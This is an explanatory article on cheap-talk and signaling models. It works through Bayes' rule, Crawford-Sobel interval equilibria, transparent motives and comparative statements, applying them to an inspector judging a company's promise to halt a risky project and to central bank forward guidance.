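# Cheap talk and signaling models of organizations announcing their own future actions

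## Announcements of future action as messages in a game

Organizations often announce what they will do later. A central bank describes the interest rates it expects to set, a manufacturer says it will leave a country, and an AI developer says it would stop building more capable models if they proved too dangerous. Such statements are easy to make, and most leave the organization free to act otherwise. Game theory offers two families of models for working out how much a listener can learn from them. Cheap-talk models assume that making a statement has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, while in signaling models the speaker gives up something of value and listeners learn from its willingness to do so.

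An example with one company and one outsider illustrates the basic ideas. The company is working on a risky project and says it will stop if the project fails a certain safety test. An inspector hears this and has to decide how closely to supervise the company. Close supervision ties up staff she could use elsewhere and slows the company down. Light supervision is fine if the company really would stop, but dangerous otherwise. Nobody has run the test yet, and she can't observe what the managers intend to do.

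### The players and what they know

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Here the company is the sender and the inspector is the receiver.

A company's type is what it privately knows about itself, most importantly how much it would give up to keep its word. Two types are enough for now. If the test failed, a sincere company would halt and bear the loss, while an insincere one would carry on. The failed test is the trigger, the event that is supposed to set off the announced action.

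The company, which knows its type, first chooses a message, which may be silence. The inspector observes the message but never the type, and then chooses a level of supervision. Her estimate of the company's type before the message is her prior belief, and her estimate after it is her posterior belief. If the two are the same, she has learned nothing about the company's type from the message.

### What makes talk cheap

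*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The company's press release meets all three conditions. It costs almost nothing, and an insincere company pays no more for it than a sincere one. It is nonbinding because the managers can still choose either course after a failed test. It is nonverifiable because the inspector cannot check it on the day it is issued.

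The second mark is easy to underrate when the speaker is a solemn institution. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, told the public it meant to keep interest rates low for a long time. As Bassetto (2019) points out in *Forward Guidance*, its rate-setting committee still met eight times a year and could have raised rates by a simple vote at any meeting. Going back on its word might have damaged the bank's credibility, but that damage would have come from the public's later reaction. The statement itself removed none of the bank's options, so Bassetto still treats it as cheap talk.

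The third feature separates cheap talk, in which every type of sender can send any message, from the disclosure of evidence. In models of verifiable information, the truth limits which messages a sender can send (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). For example, a company that failed an audit cannot produce a certificate saying it passed.

Cheap talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but people respond to it, and their responses do affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin attribute the idea that cheap talk must be meaningless to a verbal confusion. If a misled listener would make a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

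Their example involves a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely and must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Each cell in the table below gives Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High (both versions) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
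| Low, first version | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, second version | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the first version, a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job. She says that her ability is low, Rayco believes her, and both benefit. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds it hard to monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. Either type would now say "my ability is high", so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In both versions, the message itself doesn't affect Sally's payoff. They differ only in what a low-ability Sally gains if Rayco believes her ability is high.

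The company resembles the second Sally if it prefers light supervision regardless of type, which is surely the usual case. It could resemble the first if its managers dread an accident and doubt that they could bring themselves to stop a profitable project, since they might then want an inspector on the premises and say so. Crawford and Sobel showed that in intermediate cases, where interests partly conflict, a sender can credibly name a range but not an exact value. *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989) was an early application of this result to a central bank announcing its own future policy.

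### How far a message should move a belief

Bayes' rule tells the inspector how much to revise her estimate. It is simplest in the odds form, which Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write out for any two rival hypotheses. With S for a sincere company, I for an insincere one and m for the message:

$$\frac{P(S\mid m)}{P(I\mid m)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(m\mid S)}{P(m\mid I)}$$

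The left side is the posterior odds, and the first term on the right is the prior odds. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a sincere company is to send the message than an insincere one.

Suppose the inspector initially thinks that one company in four is sincere, so her prior odds are 1 to 3. If 90 percent of sincere companies would promise to halt, compared with 30 percent of insincere ones, a promise has a likelihood ratio of 3. The posterior odds are then 3 to 3, and her estimate rises from 25 percent to 50 percent. If 90 percent of both types would make the promise, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 25 percent, however firm the wording.

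Silence is also informative. In the first case, 10 percent of sincere companies and 70 percent of insincere ones say nothing, a ratio of 1 to 7, so silence lowers her estimate that a company is sincere from 25 percent to about 4.5 percent. A promise can raise her estimate only if its absence would lower it, because her posteriors, weighted by how often she hears each message, must average out to her prior.

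The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* uses the same arithmetic to show what a doctor should make of a positive test. But the company chooses its words with the inspector's reaction in mind, whereas a disease has no control over a test's error rates.

In the example where 90 percent of sincere companies and 30 percent of insincere ones make a promise, the 30 percent may not last. If the inspector relaxes supervision gradually as her estimate of a company's sincerity rises, the 70 percent of insincere companies that stay silent get the tightest supervision. They have every reason to start promising, since a promise requires nothing of them and would get them lighter supervision. As more of them promise, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 towards 1, and it stops falling only when a promise no longer reduces supervision. The 30 percent is therefore stable only if something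 holds insincere companies back, either a preference for being supervised or a consequence of promising that they would not accept.

An equilibrium is a state in which this kind of adjustment has stopped. Cheap-talk theorists use a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has three requirements in Wolitzky's statement. Each type of sender sends a message that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver responds as best serves her, given her beliefs. Those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule for every message that senders actually use.

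Equilibria differ in how much they reveal about the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver keeps her prior beliefs. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different messages, so she learns the sender's type, as Rayco does in the first version of the Sally story. Many cases fall in between, with messages that change the receiver's beliefs without fully revealing the type.

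### Facts and plans

When managers say "A six-month halt would cost us a tenth of our revenue," they are reporting a fact about the company. The statement is already true or false, they know which, and the inspector only has to worry about whether they have a reason to misreport. "We will halt if the test fails" is about a choice that nobody has made yet, so the managers can mean it and still choose otherwise when the time comes, for example because investors are pressing them or a rival is about to launch.

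Farrell and Rabin express the difference as questions for the listener. Two apply to both facts and plans. If the statement is true, would the speaker want me to believe it? If it is false, would the speaker still want me to believe it? A third applies only to plans. Once the speaker thinks I believe it, does the speaker have a reason to follow through? Rayco's opinion of Sally doesn't affect her ability, but a listener's belief can change what a speaker later wants to do. The inspector's belief may give the company less reason to follow through, because if she withdraws her staff, nobody will be there to notice that the project kept running.

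Plans and facts are still closely tied, as Bassetto's model shows. In each period, a government may announce the inflation rate it will choose, households form their expectations, and the government then sets inflation as it pleases. When households know everything the government knows, announcements do not change the set of equilibrium payoffs. They become useful when the government has private information, especially about its own preferences or beliefs. Households may not care about these for their own sake, but they want to predict policy, and a statement about future policy gives them the information they need to do so.

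Applied to the company, the result implies that an inspector who already knew exactly what the managers would sacrifice could work out for herself whether they would halt. The promise can inform her only by revealing the managers' type. This raises the question of why the company should announce a plan rather than describe its finances and chain of command. Duarte (2019), in *Comment on "Forward guidance"*, agrees that cheap talk is useful only when there is private information, but finds it still unclear when an institution should announce future policy and when it should be more transparent in general.

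Bassetto's model also assumes that households learn by the next period whatever the government knew in this one, which makes it easier for them to catch a government that did not do what it should have. Bassetto conjectures that the results extend to cases where households never find out, but does not analyze them. The inspector could easily be in such a case, since a company can go for years without a failed test.

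Writers on central banks distinguish Delphic from Odyssean readings of a statement about the future. In a Delphic statement, named for the oracle, the bank shares what it knows about the likely course of its policy. In an Odyssean one, named for Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, the bank means to commit itself to a course. Bassetto thinks no real statement is purely one or the other. The company's announcement also mixes the two, and the managers themselves may not be able to say which they meant.

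They may not have settled the question in private, perhaps because they expect to halt but are unsure whether their board will agree. In that case they can only estimate θ, the true probability that the company halts if the trigger is met. The sincere and insincere companies in the earlier arithmetic are the extreme cases, with θ equal to 1 and 0. A company's estimate of its own θ is also private, so the company can report it honestly, inflate it or state it vaguely. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025) models a central bank that announces noisy forecasts to a public with its own opinion of how confident the bank is. The mismatch between that opinion and the bank's actual confidence leads the bank to be deliberately imprecise, though less so the more confident it is.

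### Babbling is always possible

If the inspector believes that corporate statements about safety are noise, she sets her level of supervision based on her prior of 25 percent, whatever the company says. The company then gains nothing from choosing one message over another, so it can choose without regard to its type. If it does, its messages carry no information about its type, and she is right to ignore them. This is a babbling equilibrium, which differs from pooling only in that the messages may vary, as long as the variation is unrelated to type.

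That reasoning did not depend on what the company wants, so every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. Crawford (1998) observes in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that it persists even when sender and receiver have identical preferences. The friendly version of the Sally story therefore has one too. With even odds on her ability, Rayco expects 1.5 from giving her the undemanding job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one, so if it ignores what she says, it always picks the undemanding job. If Sally has high ability, she ends up bored and Rayco is worse off too.

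Theorists usually try to rule this out with a refinement, an extra test that discards implausible equilibria. Traditional refinements compare payoffs, but cheap-talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs, so Crawford finds that these tests cannot distinguish one message from another. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two types, two messages and two actions, in which both players earn 2 if the action matches the type and 0 if it does not. In one equilibrium, the sender randomizes between using the words in their normal sense and using them in reverse, the receiver randomizes over how to interpret them, and each earns 1 on average. The standard refinements do not rule out this equilibrium.

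Their own remedy starts by assuming that the players share an ordering of messages, so that higher types never send lower messages than lower types do, and higher messages never lead to lower actions. They then delete every strategy for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. In the small example, both steps are needed to eliminate every outcome except the informative one.

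Farrell and Rabin reach a similar conclusion by appealing to common sense. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" On this view, communication can fail because listeners don't believe a message, but not because they don't understand it, and babbling between people with no reason to lie is absurd.

That seems right for Sally. The argument fits the company a little less well because it assumes a shared language, and "halt" could mean ending the project or pausing it for two weeks. What counts as "fails" also depends on who grades the test.

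In theory, a sender can't convey any useful information to a receiver whose interests are perfectly opposed to its own. When their interests overlap enough, the sender can convey some, but is not guaranteed to. Crawford concludes that evidence about how people actually behave matters more here than in most of game theory, particularly evidence from experiments, where the researcher can control what each player knows and stands to gain.

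## How a sender's bias limits what it can say

In one version of the Sally story the applicant tells the truth, and in the other her claims carry no information. Many real senders fall in between, wanting somewhat more trust than the facts warrant. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such a sender can convey. In their best-known example, the answer depends only on the bias b, the gap between what the sender wants the receiver to believe or do and what the truth would warrant.

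### The game with a continuous type

Suppose for now that the company knows its own θ, the true chance that it halts after a failed test. The inspector knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After hearing the company, she chooses a degree of trust a, which determines how lightly she supervises. She wants a to equal θ, while the company wants it to equal θ + b. Each side loses the square of the miss:

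$$U_{\text{inspector}}=-(a-\theta)^2,\qquad U_{\text{company}}=-(a-\theta-b)^2$$

The message appears in neither formula, so this is a cheap talk model. With squared losses, the inspector does best by setting a to the average value of θ given what she has heard. If she has heard nothing useful, that average is 0.5.

With a bias of 0.05, a company whose true chance is 0.20 wants the inspector to treat it as 0.25, but no higher. This is a strong assumption, though it might hold if too much trust is dangerous for the company, for instance because its managers fear an accident that an inspector would have prevented. Describing a company that wants as much trust as possible, whatever its θ, requires a different model.

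### Deriving the intervals

In every equilibrium of this game, the company in effect divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports only which one contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such equilibria exist, and gave a correct one.

The N intervals have boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1. When the company reports an interval, θ is equally likely to be anywhere inside it, so the inspector sets her trust at the midpoint.

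Now take a company whose θ sits exactly on the boundary tᵢ. It could report the interval below or the interval above. If it strictly preferred the upper one, companies just below the boundary would prefer it too and would misreport, so the boundary could not stay where it was. The boundary company must therefore be indifferent, which means that the two midpoints are equally far from its ideal, tᵢ + b:

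$$(t_i+b)-\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}=\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}-(t_i+b)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1}-t_i=(t_i-t_{i-1})+4b$$

So each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, which offsets the company's incentive to exaggerate. A company at the boundary between two intervals wants a little more trust than it deserves, so it hesitates to claim the higher interval only if that interval's midpoint is above the level of trust it wants. Checking the boundaries is enough, because a company with a higher θ always has a stronger preference for the higher report.

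If the lowest interval has width w, the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

$$Nw+2N(N-1)b=1$$

Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

### What a bias of 0.05 allows

At b = 0.05, the left side of that condition is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three intervals. The lowest then has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the next two are wider than the lowest by 0.2 and 0.4.

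| Company's report | θ lies between | Inspector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.133 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.467 and 1 | 0.73 |

A company with θ = 0.40 would like the inspector to believe 0.45. Reporting "medium" would leave the inspector's belief 0.15 too low, while "high" would make it 0.28 too high, so the company truthfully reports "medium". The labels don't matter. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) remarks that the names of football teams would work as well.

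The intervals are very unequal. "Low" is fairly precise because few companies would want to claim it falsely. "High" is the firmest promise a company can make, but also the vaguest. It covers more than half the scale, so a company that is certain to halt gets the same estimate, 0.73, as one that would halt slightly less than half the time. A sincere company can't fix this by choosing different words.

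Even so, the inspector learns a lot. Before the message, the variance of θ is 1/12, or about 0.083. Afterwards it averages

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

which comes to about 0.016 here. The message has removed 81 percent of the variance, and the standard deviation, a measure of her typical error, has fallen from 0.29 to 0.13. The same calculation for other biases shows how quickly this benefit shrinks.

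| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Where the top interval starts | Share of variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With a bias of 0.20, the company can credibly say only whether its chance of halting is above or below 10 percent. With a bias of 0.25, it can't credibly say even that, and its messages convey no information (babbling). At that bias, a company with no chance of halting wants the inspector to estimate its chance at 0.25. If it admits this and she believes it, her estimate is 0, and if it says nothing useful, her estimate is 0.5. Both are 0.25 away from what it wants, so it gains nothing by admitting the truth. With any larger bias, it would rather not admit it.

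In these formulas, *b* is the distance between what the two sides want. Suppose the inspector thinks too much trust is worse than too little, so she sets *a* 0.05 below her estimate. If the company wants *a* to be 0.05 above the truth, the effective bias is 0.10, and the number of intervals falls from three to two. Her caution may be reasonable, but it reduces what the company is willing to tell her.

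The company doesn't gain from its bias on average, either, because the inspector's estimates still average out to her prior of 0.5. Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's remaining variance plus b², which is about 0.018 at b = 0.05. Before learning θ, the company would prefer to commit to reporting it truthfully, if it could, because its expected loss would then be only b², or 0.0025.

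A bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, but the game also has an equilibrium with two intervals, divided at 0.4, and a babbling equilibrium. One argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium uses a test called "no incentive to separate", which Sobel (2007) presents in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. The test rejects an equilibrium if the lowest type would rather the receiver knew its type. A company with θ = 0 wants an estimate of 0.05. Babbling gives it 0.5 and the two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.2, and it would prefer the estimate of 0 it would get if the inspector knew its type. The three-interval equilibrium gives it 0.07, which it prefers to 0. The test is plausible because the inspector knows that companies exaggerate upwards, so she has little reason to doubt one that says it would never halt. One formal justification for the test assumes a very small cost of lying.

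### Why an exact figure fails

If the inspector took percentages at face value, a company with θ = 0.60 would announce 65 percent. Once she noticed the habit, she would subtract 5 points from every figure, so the company would announce 70. She would then subtract 10, and it would announce 75. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich 1995) describes the same process between a regulator and a bank that wants to take slightly more risk than the regulator likes. The regulator understates how much risk it would accept, the bank allows for the understatement, and the regulator understates further.

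Any two different estimates that companies bring about in equilibrium must be at least 2b apart, by an argument adapted from Wolitzky's proof. Some company with a θ between the two estimates is indifferent between them. Only companies with a θ no higher than the indifferent company's choose the lower estimate, so that estimate can't exceed the indifferent company's θ. With squared losses, the indifferent company's ideal estimate, θ + b, is exactly halfway between the two. The halfway point is therefore at least b above the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is at least b above the halfway point.

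This holds for any prior the inspector might have, although the rule that each interval is 4b wider than the last depends on θ being evenly spread. With a bias of 0.05, no two credible estimates can be less than 0.10 apart. A company may publish a figure such as 62 percent, but the inspector can learn no more from it than from a coarse grade.

Coarse grades work because they make small lies impossible, leaving the company at 0.40 with only a lie too big for its taste.

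### A central bank that talks about its own future policy

Stein applied this reasoning to the Federal Reserve. *Can the government talk cheap?* (Conlon, 1994) describes Stein's model as having two periods. In both, the Fed has a target for the interest rate, which the public knows and Stein sets at zero for convenience. It also has a target for the exchange rate, T, which the public does not know. Its only instrument is the money supply in the second period. More money pushes the exchange rate up and the interest rate down, so the Fed can't reach both targets and plans a compromise, a money supply of T/2.

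The exchange rate in the first period depends on what people expect the bank to do in the second. It reaches the bank's target, T, only if they expect a money supply of T. The bank plans a money supply of T/2 but wants people to expect T. They would expect T if they thought the target was 2T, so the bias is as large as the target.

Economists call this kind of problem time inconsistency. An organization wants others to believe in a plan now, but will want to depart from it once their belief has had its effect. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea central to economic policy in 1977, and *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) applies it to inflation. The central bank in their model wants more output than the economy normally produces, and only surprise inflation can raise output.

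Suppose that normal output is 2 percent below what the bank wants, that the bank cares equally about output and inflation, and that it promises inflation of 2 percent. If employers and workers believe the promise when they set wages, the bank does best by delivering 3 percent, since the surprise raises output. But employers and workers can work this out, so they set wages for higher inflation, which in turn raises the inflation rate that is best for the bank. Expected and actual inflation settle at 4 percent. Because wages already allow for that rate, output is no higher than if the bank had kept its promise.

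The company could face the same problem as Stein's bank, because one later decision must serve two purposes. Before the test, trust brings the company lighter supervision and perhaps customers. After a failed test, it has already enjoyed those benefits, and halting would cost it revenue.

An exact announcement fails for Stein's bank much as it did for the company. If the public believed exact targets, a bank with a target of 10 would announce 20. If the public halved every announcement, it would announce 40. Ranges can work, and the boundaries between them follow from the same indifference condition as before. A bank whose target is exactly on the boundary aᵢ wants people to believe 2aᵢ, so that value must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighboring ranges. This gives

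$$a_{i+1}=6a_i-a_{i-1}$$

If the first two boundaries are 0 and 1, the next two are 6 and 35, with a mirror image for negative targets. A bank with a target of 5 wants the public to believe 10. If it truthfully says "between 1 and 6", people infer 3.5, which is 6.5 too low. If it says "between 6 and 35", they infer 20.5, which is 10.5 too high, so it tells the truth. Because the bias grows with the target, a bank can announce a modest target fairly precisely but an ambitious one only roughly.

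All this depends on banks with different targets wanting the public to believe different things. Oh and Garfinkel's bank also has a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. The forecast affects how much money the bank must issue to produce a given inflation rate, but not the inflation rate the bank wants people to expect, which is always low. The public could therefore learn nothing from a bare announcement of that forecast, even a vague one. *When and how much to talk*, a working paper on monetary policy with private information, finds that imprecise announcements are informative only if the authority can somehow restrict its own later choices. Doing so can be very harmful, because the authority gives up flexibility that it would otherwise put to good use.

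The Federal Reserve has alternated between more and less precise guidance. According to Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026), the bank said in 2011 that rates would stay low "at least through mid-2013", and at other times said only that policy would depend on the data. Even the 2011 statement gave a minimum period for low rates, not a date for the first increase. The researchers studied Treasury markets from 1994 to 2025 and found that prices reacted more strongly to news when the bank's guidance was more precise. They think precise guidance about rates over several years can backfire, because markets then react sharply to every word. This gives even a bank with no wish to mislead anyone a reason to be vague, so vague language alone is weak evidence of bias.

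### What stops the sender from choosing its own range

Conlon accepts Stein's arithmetic but asks why the bank would stick to the listed ranges. The same objection applies to the company. With θ = 0.40, it wants an estimate of 0.45, which none of the three grades produces. If it instead says that its chance of halting is "between 28 and 62 percent", and the inspector takes this literally, her estimate is 0.45. Other companies would soon write their own ranges too. The inspector would learn to discount them, and the three grades would fail just as exact figures did.

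The company keeps to the grades only if it gains nothing from custom wording. For example, the inspector might treat any unfamiliar range as a plain "medium". But then, as the company's stated range gradually rises, her estimate stays at 0.30 for a while and has to jump to 0.73 at some point. Conlon finds such jumps implausible when the listener is the general public, whose expectations should change only slightly when a government changes its wording slightly. Haubrich adds that a large and varied audience makes the problem worse, since each listener may jump at a different point and the average response is then smooth. He calls the theory an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" explanation of vague announcements.

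The objection is strong against free-form press releases but weaker when someone other than the sender fixes the list of answers. An inspector who gives the company a form with three boxes rules out custom ranges, although she can't control what the boxes come to mean. Suppose the form defines them as equal thirds of the scale and she initially believes the answers. A company with θ = 0.30 wants 0.35, which is closer to the middle of the second box (0.50) than the first (0.17), so it ticks the second. Once she allows for this, companies adjust again. In the three-grade equilibrium, the boxes have the meanings shown in the earlier table, with divisions at 0.133 and 0.467, however the form defines them.

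Haubrich concludes from the theory that pressing an agency for more detail may achieve little, because its bias remains. He expected videotapes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings to show officials being as vague there as they were in public. More precise and truthful statements would require bringing the interests of the agency and its audience closer together or making commitments credible.

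### A company that has not made up its mind

So far the company has known its own θ. If its managers have only a best guess, the formulas change little, since with squared losses the guess takes the place of θ. But a company that knows little about its future conduct will rarely have a best guess near 0 or 1. If best guesses are evenly spread between 0.3 and 0.7, the intervals have to fit into a width of 0.4. At b = 0.05 there is room for two intervals, divided at 0.4. At b = 0.10 there is room for only one, so the company can say nothing credible, although a fully informed company with the same bias could still use two grades.

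Some kinds of ignorance within the company can also make its reports more informative. With a bias of 0.10, a company that knows θ exactly can support two grades, and the inspector's remaining variance is 0.031. If the managers know only which quarter of the scale θ is in, perhaps because the board has only chosen among four broad policies, their best guesses are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A company at 0.375 wants an estimate of 0.475, but the next one up is 0.625, which is further from 0.475 than 0.375 is. All four types therefore report honestly, and the remaining variance drops to 0.005, about a sixth of its value when the company knows θ exactly.

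The company also benefits, because its expected loss falls along with hers. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) proves more generally that whenever blurring a fully informed sender's information benefits the sender, it also benefits the receiver. This works only if the inspector knows how little the managers know. If the managers can privately work out whether they are near the top or the bottom of their quarter, small lies become possible again.

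When a board makes the decision, θ is the chance that a majority votes to halt, which depends on what the managers tell the directors. *Going Public* (2026) models a principal who privately sees a test result and needs other people's approval to launch a project. If she is willing to propose it and can message them separately, she sends each person the message most likely to make them accept. Managers determined to continue after a failed test could do the same with their directors. An organization that honestly announces "the board would halt" might therefore be assuming that the managers will tell the board plainly about the failure.

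An outsider could ask the directors individually, but each may exaggerate to pull the overall impression their way. Kawamura, who studies how decision makers consult groups about public goods, finds that yes-or-no messages are robust when exaggeration is the main problem. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a bias between about 0.083 and 0.25 leaves room for only two grades. Asking a director "Would you vote to halt?" may therefore lose little information compared with asking for a percentage.

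The limits also assume a single conversation over a clear channel. *Noisy talk* studies messages that sometimes get garbled and finds that, when types are evenly spread and losses are squared, a little noise improves welfare at almost every level of bias. Repetition could matter more. If the sender and receiver talk repeatedly and the truth comes out each time, the receiver can threaten to ignore a sender who lies, which can support complete honesty. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, point out that carrying out the threat hurts both sides, so both would be tempted to call it off. With that temptation taken into account, the receiver can no longer get close to her best outcome. She can still get honest reports, but has to give the sender part of what it wants in return. For the inspector, that would mean supervising a little more lightly than she thinks best.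 She would also need to find out afterwards whether each report was true, which she can't do while the company keeps passing its tests.

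## Senders who always want to look cautious, and more than one audience

In the interval calculations, a company with a 20 percent chance of halting wanted the inspector to believe the chance was 25 percent, and no higher. Many real companies would be happy for the inspector to believe 90 percent. If regulators, customers and recruits all treat a developer better when they think it is more likely to halt, the developer wants their estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the true chance. Economists say such a sender has transparent motives, meaning that every type wants the same response and the receiver knows it.

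### Why a lone claim of caution is babbling

Suppose the company's payoff depends only on the inspector's estimate of θ and always rises with it. Then all messages that companies use in equilibrium must lead her to the same estimate. If one message led her to estimate 0.6 and another led her to estimate 0.4, every company, whatever its θ, would do better with the first, so none would send the second. The same is true of any two unequal estimates. Since her estimates average out to her prior of 0.5, the shared estimate must be 0.5.

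With only two types, sincere and insincere, her estimate fully describes her belief, so no message can change her belief. When θ can take any value, a message can change her belief slightly without changing her estimate. For example, companies with a θ near the middle could send one message and companies near either end another, and she would estimate 0.5 in both cases. She would learn something about θ, but it wouldn't change how closely she supervises.

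The fact that every developer makes such claims is therefore weak evidence that any of them would halt. If the inspector would assume that a silent company wouldn't halt, all types promise to halt, and a promise has a likelihood ratio of 1. Bayes' rule allows her assumption because no company is ever silent in this equilibrium.

### Making the favorite claim less reliable

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the general theory of senders whose payoff depends on what the receiver does and not on their own type. Such a sender must expect the same payoff from every message it uses, a condition explained in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023). Different messages can still lead the receiver to different beliefs if the sender's payoff does not simply rise with a single estimate. Lipnowski and Ravid's main observation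 is that the sender can then gain credibility by "degrading self-serving information", or making its favorite claim less reliable.

Suppose the inspector can license a biology project, a security project or neither. The company would halt exactly one of the two after a failed test. It knows which one, but the inspector thinks each is equally likely. A license for the biology project is worth 2 to the company, and one for the security project is worth 1. The inspector gains 1 from licensing the project that the company would halt and loses 3 from licensing the other, so she licenses a project only if she is at least 75 percent sure that the company would halt it.

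If the company's messages carry no information, the inspector licenses neither project and both sides get 0. If she took the company's word, it would always name the biology project. Suppose instead that a company that would halt the biology project always names it, and that a company that would halt the security project names the biology project a third of the time. A company that names the biology project is then telling the truth 75 percent of the time. At that probability the inspector is indifferent between granting and refusing the biology license, so she is willing to grant it half the time. If she does, naming the biology project brings the company 1 on average and naming the security project brings it 1 for certain, so it has no reason to change its behavior. Compared with uninformative messages, the company's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the inspector's from 0 to 1/3.

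On a graph of the company's payoff against her probability that it would halt the biology project, the payoff is 1 up to 25 percent, 0 from there to 75 percent, and 2 above that. Lipnowski and Ravid prove the general rule that a sender's best payoff from cheap talk is the height of the graph's quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and has no dip. Here, filling in the dip lifts the middle from 0 to 1. When the payoff only rises with her probability, there is no dip to fill, so a lone claim of caution gains the company nothing.

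A company that could commit to honest reports would get 1.5 on average, and the inspector would get 1, so both lose from the company's inability to commit. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022), the most a sender can get with full commitment is given by the concave envelope, which is never lower than the quasiconcave envelope that gives the limit for cheap talk. According to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), this kind of inefficiency is normal, because with transparent motives a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the sender is certain to get its favorite action.

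The arrangement is also fragile. If the inspector granted the biology license 60 percent of the time instead of 50, every company would name the biology project, and she would go back to refusing both.

### Saying which danger would stop the company

A company with transparent motives has a more robust option if it can talk about two dangers at once. Suppose it would halt with one probability if a model could help people make biological weapons, and with another if a model were good at hacking. The two probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the company wants to maximize the sum of the inspector's estimates of them.

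It now says, "We would sooner halt over biological risk than over hacking." If she believes this, her estimate for biological risk becomes the average of the larger of two random draws. The larger draw is below x with probability x², so its average is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx=\frac{2}{3}$$

Her estimate for hacking becomes 1/3. The opposite statement would swap the two estimates. The two estimates add up to 1 either way, as they did before the company spoke, so the company gains nothing by lying about the order.

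Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that a sender with transparent motives can always make some credible comparative statement, even when one danger matters more than the other. Suppose the estimate for biological risk counts double. The plain ranking then fails because "biological" is worth 5/3 to the company and "hacking" only 4/3, so all companies say "biological". But the company can use a different comparison, saying "hacking" whenever its chance of halting over hacking is more than 0.18 plus 0.65 times its chance of halting over biological risk. The inspector's estimates are then as follows, with the last column calculated before rounding.

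| Company's statement | Estimate for biological risk | Estimate for hacking | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Biological" | 0.61 | 0.29 | 1.50 |
| "Hacking" | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.50 |

A geometric argument shows why such a scale always exists. Each possible pair of chances is a point in a square, and a straight line divides the companies that say "biological" from those that say "hacking". If the line makes a half turn around a fixed point, the two groups swap, and so do the payoffs from the two statements, so the payoffs must be equal at some point during the turn. Lipnowski and Ravid build on this reasoning in the supplement to their paper.

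Longer rankings can be much more informative. If the company ranks ten independent dangers, the inspector's variance about each falls to 18 percent of its original value, compared with 67 percent when the company ranks two. The inspector's ten estimates add up to 5 whatever the ranking, so the company again has no reason to lie.

But the dangers are unlikely to be independent. The same managers, with the same investors and cash reserves, would decide whether to halt in each case. To the extent that one level of caution drives all the chances of halting, a ranking shows only how those chances compare. A company with chances of 4 and 2 percent gives the same ranking as one with chances of 98 and 96 percent. The inspector can use the ranking to decide which projects to watch most closely, but not how many staff to send.

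Comparisons also stop being credible if the inspector doesn't know how much the company gains from each estimate, because she then can't tell which scale it is using. A company may also prefer to say nothing if she bases her supervision on the lower of her two estimates, because a ranking she believes cuts that estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that the sender benefits from comparative talk if its preferences are quasiconvex, which roughly means that it likes uneven estimates at least as much as even ones.

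A different problem arises when the receiver can refuse every option. Che et al., in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about which project is best but is more eager for one to go ahead. If the adviser always named the best project, the decision maker would be more willing to proceed with some recommendations than with others. The adviser therefore sometimes recommends those projects even when another is better. A developer seeking approval for one of several models could similarly be tempted to say that the model most likely to be approved is its safest.

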